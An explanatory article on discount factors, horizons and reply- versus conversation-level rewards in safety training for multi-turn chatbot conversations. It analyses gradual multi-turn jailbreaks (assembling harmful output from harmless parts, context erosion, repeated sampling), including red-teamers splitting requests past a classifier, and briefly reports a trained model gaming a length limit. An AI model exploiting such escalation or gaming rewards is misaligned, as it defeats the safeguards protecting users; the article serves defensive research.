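# Discounting and time horizons in safety training for multi-turn conversations

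## A conversation as a sequence of rewarded decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, the result receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. AI companies apply it to chatbots that have already learned to predict text, to make their replies more helpful and less harmful. Early training scored one reply at a time. But a reply can cause harm many messages later, and researchers now also train models on whole conversations. This requires deciding how much a harm near the end of a conversation should count against a reply near the beginning. The training objective, which is the quantity the algorithm tries to increase, sets this weight largely through how steeply it discounts later turns and how far ahead it counts them at all.

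### States, replies and the user's next message

The usual mathematical model of a sequence of rewarded decisions is the Markov decision process. In each state, a decision-maker picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) applies this to conversation by treating the whole dialogue so far as the state and the language model's next reply as the action. The user is the environment, and the next state is the dialogue with the model's reply and the user's response added. From here on, a *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it, so the state at turn 5 consists of four finished turns plus the user's fifth message.

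The model is a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. If a user writes "fix this function", the policy might put probability 0.7 on replies that fix it and 0.3 on replies that first ask what the function should do. In symbols, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of reply $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

The Markov assumption is that the state holds everything about the past that matters for the future. A chat history doesn't quite meet this assumption, because it may not include the user's purpose. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn work, therefore adds a hidden state that includes the user's goals and shapes the user's next message. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) applies the same idea by starting each simulated conversation from a user profile that governs the user's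 behavior and is hidden from the model. This matters a good deal for safety, because two users can send identical opening messages for opposite reasons, and the model can tell them apart only by what they write next, which depends partly on what the model asks them.

That dependence also separates a decision process from a set of exam questions. Li and colleagues distinguish static tests, where the user's messages come from a fixed transcript whatever the model replies, from interactive ones, where a clarifying question may bring out a missing constraint or a tutor's hint may change the student's next answer. A static test cannot show what a different reply at turn 2 would have led to at turn 10, because the user's later messages are already fixed.

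Training on consequences therefore needs conversations that can branch. A *rollout* is a conversation generated during training, usually with a second language model playing the user. Ten exchanges between a chatbot and a simulated customer who wants a refund make one rollout. *MIMESIS* (2026), for example, trains a user simulator, freezes it, and then samples a group of complete conversations for each task. The simulated user's messages go into the history, but the training loss excludes them because they are not the policy's decisions.

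### Reward, cost and return

*Reward* is a number for how good a reply or a conversation is, such as 1 for a correct bug fix and 0 for a wrong one. *Cost* is a number for how harmful it is, such as 0 for an ordinary answer and 5 for one that exposes somebody's home address. A designer can subtract cost from reward and train on the difference, or keep the two separate and limit only the cost. Both numbers can depend on more than the reply. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), the reward for a turn depends on the history, the reply and what follows it, so a purchase or a resolved complaint can count.

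The *return* from a given turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end. If the last three turns of a conversation earn 1, 0 and 2, the return from the first of them is 3. Many objectives shrink the later terms. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future, so with γ = 0.9 the same three turns are worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. For a conversation whose last turn is $T$, the discounted return from turn $t$ is

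$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$. The same formula with costs $c_t$ in place of rewards gives the discounted cost, and with $r_t - c_t$ it gives the two netted into one number. At γ = 1 it becomes the plain sum, or undiscounted return. At γ = 0 only the current reply counts. An equivalent way to write it is $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, which shows the mechanics better: every turn further back multiplies everything that comes later by γ once more.

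Discounting has two purposes. The first is to keep the objective well defined. The rewards of a task that never ends can sum to infinity, and a discount factor γ below 1 prevents this, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The second is to favour results that come soon. The first reason is weak for conversations, because they end, and published objectives differ on whether to discount. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* uses an undiscounted objective over a capped number of turns, while *Iterative Policy Optimization* requires γ to be strictly below 1. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, a framework for training with simulated users, implement both a plain and a discounted sum of the turn rewards, and describe the discounted one as encouraging progress in fewer turns. That is sensible for a travel-booking assistant, but it may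 not be when the late event is a harm.

The *horizon* is the number of steps that the objective counts. If a training run cuts every conversation off after five turns and scores only those turns, the horizon is five, and a harm at turn 6 does not affect the return. A discount factor has a similar but more gradual effect, because it gives later steps less weight. Its *effective horizon*, beyond which consequences count for little, is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

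A *critic* is a learned model that predicts the return from a given point in the conversation. Formally, it estimates the average of $G_t$ over everything that might follow $s_t$. If the user has one small question left, worth one point, a good critic would predict a return of about 1. After a rollout, the algorithm compares the return that followed each reply with the critic's prediction. The update makes the reply more probable if the return was higher than predicted and less probable if it was lower, with larger changes for larger differences. Some methods don't use a critic. Group relative policy optimization, which both *MIMESIS* and *UserRL* build on, samples several attempts at the same task and uses their average score as the baseline.

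This comparison is the main way a harm at turn 10 can change what the model does at turn 2. For this to work, the return that the algorithm credits to the turn-2 reply must include the harm, at a weight large enough to outweigh whatever the reply gained in the meantime. A model penalised for late harms might also generalise and become more careful early on, but the objective does not guarantee it.

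### Tokens, turns and conversations

A "step" in the definitions above can be a single token, a complete reply or a whole conversation. If each token (a word or piece of a word) is a step, the token is the action and the state is all the text before it. If each reply is a step, as in Lang and colleagues' set-up, the action is the complete reply. If the whole conversation is one step, it receives a single score. A ten-turn conversation with 200-token replies has 2,000 steps, ten steps or one.

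Researchers often work at two scales at once, the reply and the token. *ATPO* (2026), which trains models for medical dialogue, treats the full reply as a large action and the tokens inside it as small ones. *VETTA* (2026) uses a shared critic with two outputs, one estimating value from reply to reply and the other from token to token. It includes the second output because knowing that a reply was a mistake does not show which part of it was wrong.

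A single turn can contain hundreds or thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions caused an outcome, puts the typical response in early chatbot training at around 500 tokens. For models that act as agents, it cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which covers that whole task if a step is a turn but only a paragraph if a step is a token. A discount factor therefore means little unless the step is specified, and anyone comparing two training recipes should check this first. In the running example below, a step is a turn.

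### What standard chatbot training scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that produced the first widely used chatbots, mostly avoids these questions by keeping its episodes very short. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) established this pattern and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the policy received a prompt and wrote one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended.

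The paper calls this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout and has no effect on the next pull. In Lang and colleagues' terms, it is a decision process with a horizon of one. *SeeUPO* (2026) likewise treats a single-turn task as a bandit problem when each step is a whole reply, and only a multi-turn task as a full decision process, in which actions change later states. The prompt can contain earlier messages, so a model trained this way can still learn to use them, but it gets no training signal about what happens after its reply.

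Lambert notes that virtually all implementations of this method set γ to 1. They do so because the score belongs to the response as a whole, and discounting would give its tokens different weights without a principled reason. The setting doesn't reflect a commitment to count later consequences in full, since each episode has only one reply and no later turns. Lambert expects that discounting may become relevant again as models take sequences of actions, such as running code or browsing the web, whose long-term consequences differ. Long conversations raise the same issue.

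### The running example

A small invented example lets us compare objectives by arithmetic. In a ten-turn conversation, the user asks at turn 2 for help with an ambiguous project, such as a tool that collects public information about a list of named people. The tool could be for planning a class reunion or for harassing the people on the list. The assistant can either go along with the project or ask what it is for.

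If the assistant goes along, the work proceeds smoothly and the assistant earns one extra point of reward at each turn from 2 to 9. At turn 10 the project causes harm, and the assistant loses 12 points. If the assistant asks instead, it earns no extra reward and no harm follows.

| Turn | Goes along: extra reward | Goes along: cost | Asks: extra reward | Asks: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
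| 2 to 9 | 1 per turn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards are "extra" because they come on top of the ordinary reward for competent, polite replies, which the assistant earns on either path and which therefore doesn't affect the comparison. Reward and cost are measured on the same scale, so when an objective subtracts cost from reward, one point of cost cancels one point of reward.

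By turn 10 the user already has everything the project requires, so a refusal then does not prevent the harm. Real conversations usually give the model more chances to refuse, such as at turn 4 or turn 7, when the user's purpose starts to show. The example omits these chances so that the outcome depends on one early reply.

The example also treats the harm as certain, which is unrealistic because most people with an ambiguous project mean well. This makes no difference to objectives based on averages, since a certain harm of 12 has the same average as a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 120. The example will need adjusting for objectives based on the worst conversations, where the two cases differ.

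The choice is an ordinary one, and Lang and colleagues use nearly the same case to argue against collecting feedback turn by turn. They point out that a chatbot should usually answer a user directly, but that asking for details may be better when it lacks the information to answer well. They add that a rater can hardly tell which is better without seeing how the conversation goes on. In the example, a rater who sees only turn 2 compares a helpful reply with one that causes a slight delay, and neither reply shows what will happen at turn 10.

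A designer can score each reply or the finished conversation, discount the later turns or not, and add up the result or average it per turn. These choices can lead to different results in practice. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) found that in five-turn conversations with simulated users, optimising each reply alone could make the whole conversation worse, even though the individual answers looked acceptable. A designer can use the numbers in the table to work out whether a proposed objective makes the assistant go along or ask at turn 2.

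## How gradual escalation passes a check of each reply

A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get a model to give help that its developer has trained it to refuse. A *gradual multi-turn jailbreak* spreads the attempt over a series of messages that each look acceptable or nearly so. A check that judges each reply separately can pass every reply in the conversation, and a training objective that scores each reply separately has the same weakness.

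Suppose a school runs a tutoring assistant that may help with homework but must not write a graded essay for a student. If a student asks for the essay outright, the assistant refuses. But the student could instead ask for an outline, then an opening sentence for each point, then an example to go with each sentence, and finally smoother transitions. The assistant may well agree every time, since a good tutor might do any of these things, and by the end the student has an essay that the assistant wrote.

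Three mechanisms could explain how gradual escalation passes a check of each reply, and they call for different remedies. The first is *assembly*, where each part is acceptable but the combination isn't. The second is *context*, where earlier replies make a later request look more ordinary than it would on its own. The third is *repeated attempts*, where each message gives the assistant another chance to make a mistake. A single conversation can involve all three, which makes published success rates hard to interpret.

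### Assembly: a harmful whole from acceptable parts

A check of each reply compares the cost of that reply with some limit. If the limit is 5 and ten replies each cost 1, no reply comes near the limit, though the conversation costs 10 in total. Adding up the costs would be enough to catch this. The essay is a harder case, because an outline costs nothing and neither does an opening sentence. The harm lies in the combination, so that

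$$C > c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T$$

where $C$ is the cost of the whole conversation and $c_t$ is the cost of reply $t$ on its own. All the terms on the right can be zero, and then no way of adding or weighting them will produce a positive number. Someone has to score the conversation itself.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) defines two labels for each category of harm, one for an attempt to cause harm and one for harmful material. Both apply to the full conversation, because a reply that looks benign alone can be harmful given what led up to it. Having two labels helps when a user requests harmful material in pieces, since the series of requests can reveal a purpose before any forbidden material appears.

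Anthropic's earlier safeguard used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's output, and the output classifier had no access to the prompts. Red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) got past the prompt classifier by scattering a request across a larger text, so that no fragment looked harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the output together with the conversation that produced it. Red-teamers had found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the old design, and they found 2 in 226,000 against the new one, a rate the paper reports as 2.2 times lower. The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run. Two failures is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the drop is what one would expect if splitting up harmful requests was part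 of how attackers succeeded.

### Context: earlier replies change how a later request reads

The student's final request, for smoother transitions, is an ordinary edit to a draft that the assistant has mostly written itself. When the assistant goes along at turn 2, it brings a possible harm closer. It may also make itself less likely to refuse at turn 7, because its earlier replies are part of the input to its later ones.

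Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this effect inside a model. They trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell harmful single exchanges from benign ones, and the classifiers were over 99% accurate on new examples. Then they took five successful gradual jailbreaks and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received, while keeping the final harmful reply identical. With more history, the classifiers tended to mark a smaller share of that reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange.

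When the researchers pasted the whole history into a single user message, the results were nearly identical, which suggests that the effect comes mainly from the content of the earlier exchanges rather than their division into turns. Five conversations with two versions of one small model is thin evidence, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may have picked up some difference other than harmfulness.

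The more recent *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) tested three small models under three automated methods of gradual escalation. Harmful conversations became *easier* to tell from benign ones as the turns went by, again using the model's internal activations, and this worked best when the model had the full history. But the pattern that marked a conversation as harmful was only weakly related to the pattern that separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones, which the study used as a stand-in for refusal. Information about the harm was present in the model but had little to do with whether the model refused.

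The two findings are compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifiers were trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest separation from patterns learned on the last turns of long conversations. The signs of harm in a long conversation may look different from those in a single message, and a model that learned refusal from single messages would then miss them. That would be mildly encouraging for training on whole conversations, because the training could connect those signs to refusal. Neither study tested this explanation, and Husieva and Alvarez say their work doesn't identify causes.

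One harmless exchange before a harmful request has little effect by itself. When *ALTSTEER* (2026) put one benign, related question and its answer before harmful requests, the rate at which an internal refusal signal fired fell from 93.0% to 89.5%. So the larger shifts probably depend on what the earlier exchanges contain, or on how many there are.

Conversations can also get worse as they go on without a scripted attacker. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses logs of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, two to five turns long, and selects those in which the first reply met its requirements and a later one broke them. Because it selects for this pattern, it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

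### Repeated attempts: many chances of one failure

Suppose the assistant gives a harmful reply with probability $p$ at each turn, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets through $T$ turns without a failure is $(1-p)^T$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } T \text{ turns}) = 1-(1-p)^T$$

With $p = 0.02$, a single reply is safe 98% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure over 20 turns is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. To keep the 20-turn risk below 1%, the failure rate per reply has to be below about 1 in 2,000.

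The formula's result can never exceed $pT$, so repeated attempts can multiply the failure rate by at most the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% failure rate, five attempts can raise it to almost 10%, but not to 30%.

Even very safe-looking models do fail when someone simply asks again. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open model, without disguising them. Asked once, it complied with none. The researchers then sent each request 100 times in the same words, at a standard setting for randomness, and a judge model found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. (A cruder judge, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the figure at 100%. Some of those replies were incoherent or off the subject.)

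Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, measured per-reply failure rates by repeating identical prompts. The rates ranged from about 5.5% at the least random setting to 7.6% at the most random. If every prompt had a 5.5% failure rate, 20 attempts would produce at least one failure about 68% of the time.

But prompts don't all have the same failure rate, which changes the arithmetic a lot. Imagine that nine requests in ten never succeed and the tenth succeeds 20% of the time. The average is still 2%, but after 20 attempts the tenth request has almost certainly succeeded and the others still haven't, so the overall success rate is about 10% instead of 33%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) build this variation into their predictions in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*.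 In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after $N$ attempts shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. It would shrink exponentially if every request had the same $p$. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a success rate close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

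The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and within a conversation they usually aren't. A refusal stays in the history, where it could make the next refusal more likely or give the user something to argue with. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-identical repeats, varied repeats and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It recommends against merging single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn results into one measure of robustness. The formula is best read as a benchmark for what repetition alone could do.

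### How much worse models do in conversations

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compiled 537 multi-turn jailbreaks by human red-teamers into the MHJ dataset. It reported that human multi-turn attacks had success rates above 70% against defences where automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates.

That comparison changed the attacker as well as the number of turns. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) reports a cleaner one, using a new benchmark called HarmAmp. The researchers took harmful requests from existing collections and kept or rewrote those that met three conditions. The model's help had to go well beyond what a web search would provide, the result had to be something usable, such as a document or working code, and the task had to divide naturally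 into at least three stages. A language model turned each request into a plan, and people checked the plans. Those for the malicious scenarios averaged 4.2 steps.

For the test, the researchers presented the same goals in two ways. In one, a single message stated the entire goal. In the other, a simulated user worked through the plan, writing each message in light of the assistant's earlier replies. The harm score is the percentage of conversations in which the assistant produced a harmful completion, as scored by a separate classifier. On 132 malicious test scenarios the results were:

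| Model | Whole goal in one message | Goal spread over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% |

For Qwen3-4B, that is 1 scenario compared with 56. An evaluator who saw only the first column would have thought Qwen3-4B and GPT-5-mini were about equally safe.

The size of the gap is partly due to the researchers choosing tasks that split easily into stages. The gap would probably be smaller for the average harmful request. The users were also simulated, and real ones might be more inventive or less persistent.

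Guo and colleagues also tried adding existing safety classifiers, which received the whole conversation so far at every turn and warned the assistant when they flagged something. With Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective of these still left a harm score of 29.55%, while the share of harmless conversations with an unnecessary refusal rose from 8.90% to 55.48%. So access to the history is not enough if the classifier can't tell which histories are heading somewhere bad. (The researchers' own monitor, TrajSafe, did considerably better, and a later section describes it.)

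The broadest recent figures for larger commercial models come from Cisco, which sells AI security products. In May 2026, it tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Attack success rates (the share of attempts that end in a harmful response, according to a judge) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations. GPT-5.4 went from 2.74% to 24.68%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 18.10% to 73.35%. Cisco has a commercial interest in high numbers, but not all of its results show higher rates in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on 34.05% of single messages and only 7.89% of conversations, and all three Nova models did better in conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

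Other tests confirm that extra turns aren't always dangerous. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often eight models acting as agents refused after a single exchange and over a complete multi-step task. Four refused more often over the full task and four less often, with an average difference of about 6 percentage points. No one in that test was trying to erode the models' refusals. The user's behavior across turns seems to matter much more than the number of turns.

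### The objection that it is only resampling

The main objection is that multi-turn attacks work mostly by giving the attacker more tries, and that escalation adds little. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (Yang et al., 2025) found that these attacks succeed about as often as resampled single-turn attacks.

Some of a jailbreak method's apparent advantage may come from repeated tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this for single-message jailbreaks. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study of the same model had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 tries. The comparison is imperfect because the judges weren't identical and many of the 160 requests turned out not to be very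 harmful. For conversations, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that some multi-turn methods lose much of their advantage when every method gets the same number of turns and retries.

Cisco's figures look fairly vulnerable to this objection. It counted 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. Anthropic's Claude models failed on 2.19% to 3.64% of single messages. If each attack were an independent try at those rates, the formula would predict failures in roughly 10% to 16% of conversations, and Cisco measured 11.16% to 16.20%. The comparison is rough, since the single messages and the conversations may have asked for different things, but it leaves little for assembly or context to explain in these models. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives about 12%, half the rate Cisco measured. It can't explain the Nova models' results at all, because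 extra tries never lower a success rate.

HarmAmp's results are harder to explain by repeated attempts. Here too, the conversation gets several replies and the single message gets only one, but with 4.2 steps, repetition could multiply the harm score by 4.2 at most. The score rose almost ninefold for Llama-3.1-8B and 56-fold for Qwen3-4B. The compounding formula predicts about 35% and 3% for these two models, but Guo and colleagues measured 86% and 42%. Variation between requests would lower the predictions further. Conversations that ran longer than planned would raise them, but Qwen3-4B would need more than 70 independent tries to reach its score. For GPT-5-mini the prediction is zero, although no failures in 132 attempts is also consistent with a true rate of around 2%, which would compound to about 9%. Sending the single message four or five times would test this explanation more directly.

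A benchmark of AI agents that authorise payments shows a similar pattern. In *APort Vault* (2026), false claims of authority succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-message attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn ones. A few extra tries per conversation could produce that roughly threefold increase from a tiny base. Attempts based on forged receipts went from 1 success in 2,184 to 112 in 2,183, and extra tries alone could explain that increase only if each conversation contained over a hundred of them. The forged-receipt comparison is shaky because its baseline is a single success and the successes came from one cluster of similar sessions. Still, if conversations only added attempts, they should have helped every kind of attack by a similar factor, but they helped forged receipts enormously and hardly helped the other kinds.

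The objection explains the part of the gap that comes from repeated attempts, which is probably a large part of many published figures. It doesn't explain the effect of context, because Bullwinkel and colleagues held the harmful reply fixed, so the number of tries can't account for the change they measured. It also doesn't explain assembly, because resampling needs a request that states the whole goal, and a user who assembles the result from parts never has to send one. This difference would matter even if the two approaches succeeded equally often, because fifty blunt requests in a row give a simple filter fifty chances to flag one, whereas the student with the essay may give it none.

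### What a better-weighted objective could change

Changing how a training objective weights later turns would help least against repeated attempts. If every reply has the same chance $p$ of failing regardless of what came before, the reply that fails is the one that causes the harm. There is no delay to discount, so even an objective that scores each reply alone penalizes that reply in full. The remedy is to lower $p$ or limit how often someone can try. An early reply could still reduce later attempts by persuading the user to give up, but no weighting within a conversation covers a user who starts a new one.

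In the assembly case, if every reply has a cost of zero, the plain sum is zero, and so is the discounted sum for any γ. A designer therefore first needs a cost for the finished conversation, like the 12 points at turn 10 in the running example. The weighting then determines how much of this cost reaches the early replies that supplied the parts.

Weighting later turns can help most directly with the effects of context. An early reply can make the model less likely to refuse many turns later, and an objective that ignores or heavily discounts those later turns does little or nothing to discourage that reply.

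## Rewarding each reply or the whole conversation

Training can discourage an early reply because of a later harm only if that harm affects the score used to train the reply. A designer can train each reply on its own score alone, train on the sum of all the replies' scores, or give one score to the finished conversation. The designer also has to decide how much of the conversation to show the judge, the person or model that assigns the scores. These two decisions are separate, though easy to confuse. A judge can read nine turns of history and still give a score that affects only the tenth reply.

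### Three objectives

Scoring each reply alone means maximising

$$J_{\text{reply}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim D,\; a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $D$ is a collection of conversation histories. The histories are given, so nothing the policy writes at turn 2 changes what it faces at turn 10.

If the designer adds up the turn scores instead, the objective is

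$$J_{\text{sum}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \Big]$$

Here the policy itself generates the conversation with a real or simulated user. Its early replies influence which later states occur, and the algorithm credits each reply with the scores that follow it.

With one score for the finished conversation, which we can write as $\tau$, the objective is

$$J_{\text{conv}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, R(\tau) \,\big]$$

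The sum is a special case of this, where $R$ is the total of the turn scores. But $R$ can also capture a harm that appears in no single turn, such as a tutoring assistant supplying an essay in pieces.

In the running example, the assistant chooses at turn 2 between going along with an ambiguous project and asking what it is for. If training scores each reply alone, going along earns 1 point at turn 2 and asking earns 0, so the assistant learns to go along. The 12-point loss at turn 10 only makes the assistant's turn-10 reply less likely, which is too late to prevent the harm. If training instead adds up the turn scores, going along is worth 8 − 12 = −4 and asking is worth 0, so the assistant learns to ask. A conversation-level judge that totals the same points gives the same result.

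### The one-step problem is a discount factor of zero

Scoring each reply alone is the extreme case of discounting between turns. It is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so that the return from a turn is just that turn's reward.

The developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DeepMind's Sparrow learned a reward function from human preferences and then treated each turn of a dialogue as a separate one-step task. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this an "unexplained decision", since rewards in a sequential task normally accumulate until the end.

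This is consistent with the γ of 1 that Lambert found in nearly all implementations, which applies between the tokens of one reply. Between turns, the same implementations have an effective γ of 0.

When raters compare single replies, every value of the between-turn discount factor γ fits the preference data equally well, because each comparison covers one step and the discounted sum of one reward is just that reward. The choice of γ still matters a great deal once the designer uses the learned reward to train a policy over many turns.

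Knox and colleagues also give a reading on which γ = 0 does no damage. Perhaps raters don't judge a reply by its immediate reward. They may judge it by how far it falls short of the best available decision, taking the future into account. What the reward model then learns is the *optimal advantage*,

$$A^*(s_t, a_t) = Q^*(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $Q^*$ is the expected return if the policy gives reply $a_t$ and acts optimally from then on, and $V^*$ is the expected return if it acts optimally throughout. In the running example, asking has an advantage of 0 and going along has an advantage of −4. The consequences are already in the score, so a model that maximises this score one turn at a time will ask.

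According to Knox and colleagues, an earlier study found that this reading fitted a set of human preferences better than the standard assumption does. But their own 2024 experiments used simulated preferences in small grid worlds, and, as Lang and colleagues argued, raters would find conversations much harder to predict.

A rater who scores each reply by its optimal advantage would miss one of the mechanisms behind gradual jailbreaks, even with perfect foresight. The optimal advantage assumes that the model acts optimally after the current reply. An optimal model would refuse the harmful request at turn 7 no matter what it had written at turn 2, so an early reply that only weakens later refusals has an advantage of about zero. Real models sometimes give in at turn 7, and the early reply makes that more likely. To capture this effect, the score has to reflect what the *current* policy does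 in later turns, which requires generating the rest of the conversation.

### What the judge reads and which replies it trains

When the student in the essay example finally asks for smoother transitions, a judge that reads only the latest reply sees competent editing, but one that also reads the history can recognise that the essay is graded work and give the reply a low score.

If training optimises each reply alone, that low score makes the assistant less likely to smooth the transitions. It doesn't discourage the outline at turn 2 or the sentences at turn 3, although these supplied most of the essay. A history-aware judge can therefore detect escalation without penalising the earlier replies that contributed to it. The low score also counts against those replies if the designer rewards each reply with the sum of the history-aware scores from that reply onward.

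One of the newest defences, *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), deliberately trains only the last reply. At every turn, the model writes a short assessment of the user's intent, commits to a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then replies. In one version, a judge model receives the whole conversation and gives the final reply a 1 if it is safe and a 0 if it isn't. For harmless conversations, only a helpful answer earns the 1. The update trains the model on the final turn and treats all earlier turns as context.

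The researchers argue against scoring every turn because gradual jailbreaks culminate in the last one. They say that most of the scores would come from easy early turns, so the model would learn to defend only where it is easy. Across five multi-turn benchmarks, their method raised the average share of safe responses from 59.9% to 92.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 87.6% for Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain came from the new response format, which alone took Qwen3-8B to 71.1%. The models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, Llama's refusals rose from 10.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 16.8%.

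Training the last reply makes sense when the harm happens there. In the running example, it would achieve little because a refusal at turn 10 comes too late. The training might carry over to earlier turns, since the same model makes the same kind of decision at each of them, but the objective doesn't reward that.

Ma and colleagues also found a side effect of rewarding only the end of the conversation. When they limited the conversation's total length, the model learned to use up the limit on long answers to the easy early messages, which left the difficult later ones cut off or unanswered. They fixed this by limiting the length of each reply separately.

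### Evidence for conversation-level feedback

Lang and colleagues did the most to establish conversation-level feedback with a 2024 comparison on a teaching task. One language model played a teacher and another played a student with particular learning habits, such as preferring discussion to lectures. A judge model then picked which of two conversations showed better teaching.

The researchers compared this with two kinds of single-turn feedback. In the first, a judge compared two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and considered how each would affect the whole conversation. In the second, the researchers used the original policy to continue the conversation from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the finished conversations. The second kind takes the future into account, but the researchers collected it once, before the policy changed.

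The judge preferred the conversation-trained teacher to the teacher trained on single-turn rewards in 82% of comparisons with the larger model (3 billion parameters), but in only 54.8% with the smaller one (770 million). The researchers' own algorithm, which learns directly from comparisons between whole conversations, won 95.1% of the time with the larger model. But that comparison changes the learning method as well as the feedback, so the 82% is the cleaner estimate of the feedback's effect.

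Feedback from played-out replies was no better than feedback from a judge's guess. With a smaller judge model, the teacher trained on played-out replies won 48.5% of comparisons against the teacher trained on guesses and lost 59.2% against the conversation-trained teacher. Lang and colleagues suggest that estimates of a reply's consequences go out of date as training changes the policy. If that is right, a safety team can't label the long-term effects of early replies once and keep reusing the labels, because a reply that was harmless when followed by one version of the model may be harmful with another.

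The task measured good teaching and had no attacker. It shows that conversation-level feedback can teach a model to plan, but it did not test whether such feedback teaches a model to resist escalation.

### Comparing the futures of two replies

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to safety. Its method takes two replies at the same point in a conversation, continues the conversation from each, and trains the model on the difference between the two final scores. The loss function comes from *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which developed it for helpfulness. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply in a related way, by the average outcome of simulated conversations that follow it.

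The derivation starts from the quantity we would like to know. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the expected final score if the model gives reply $a_t$ and the current policy finishes the conversation. The new policy should choose replies with a high $Q$ but stay close to the old one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ Q(s_t, a_t) \big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and a larger $\eta$ permits larger changes. This problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows with its $Q$:

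$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)\, e^{\eta Q(s_t, a_t)}}{Z(s_t)}$$

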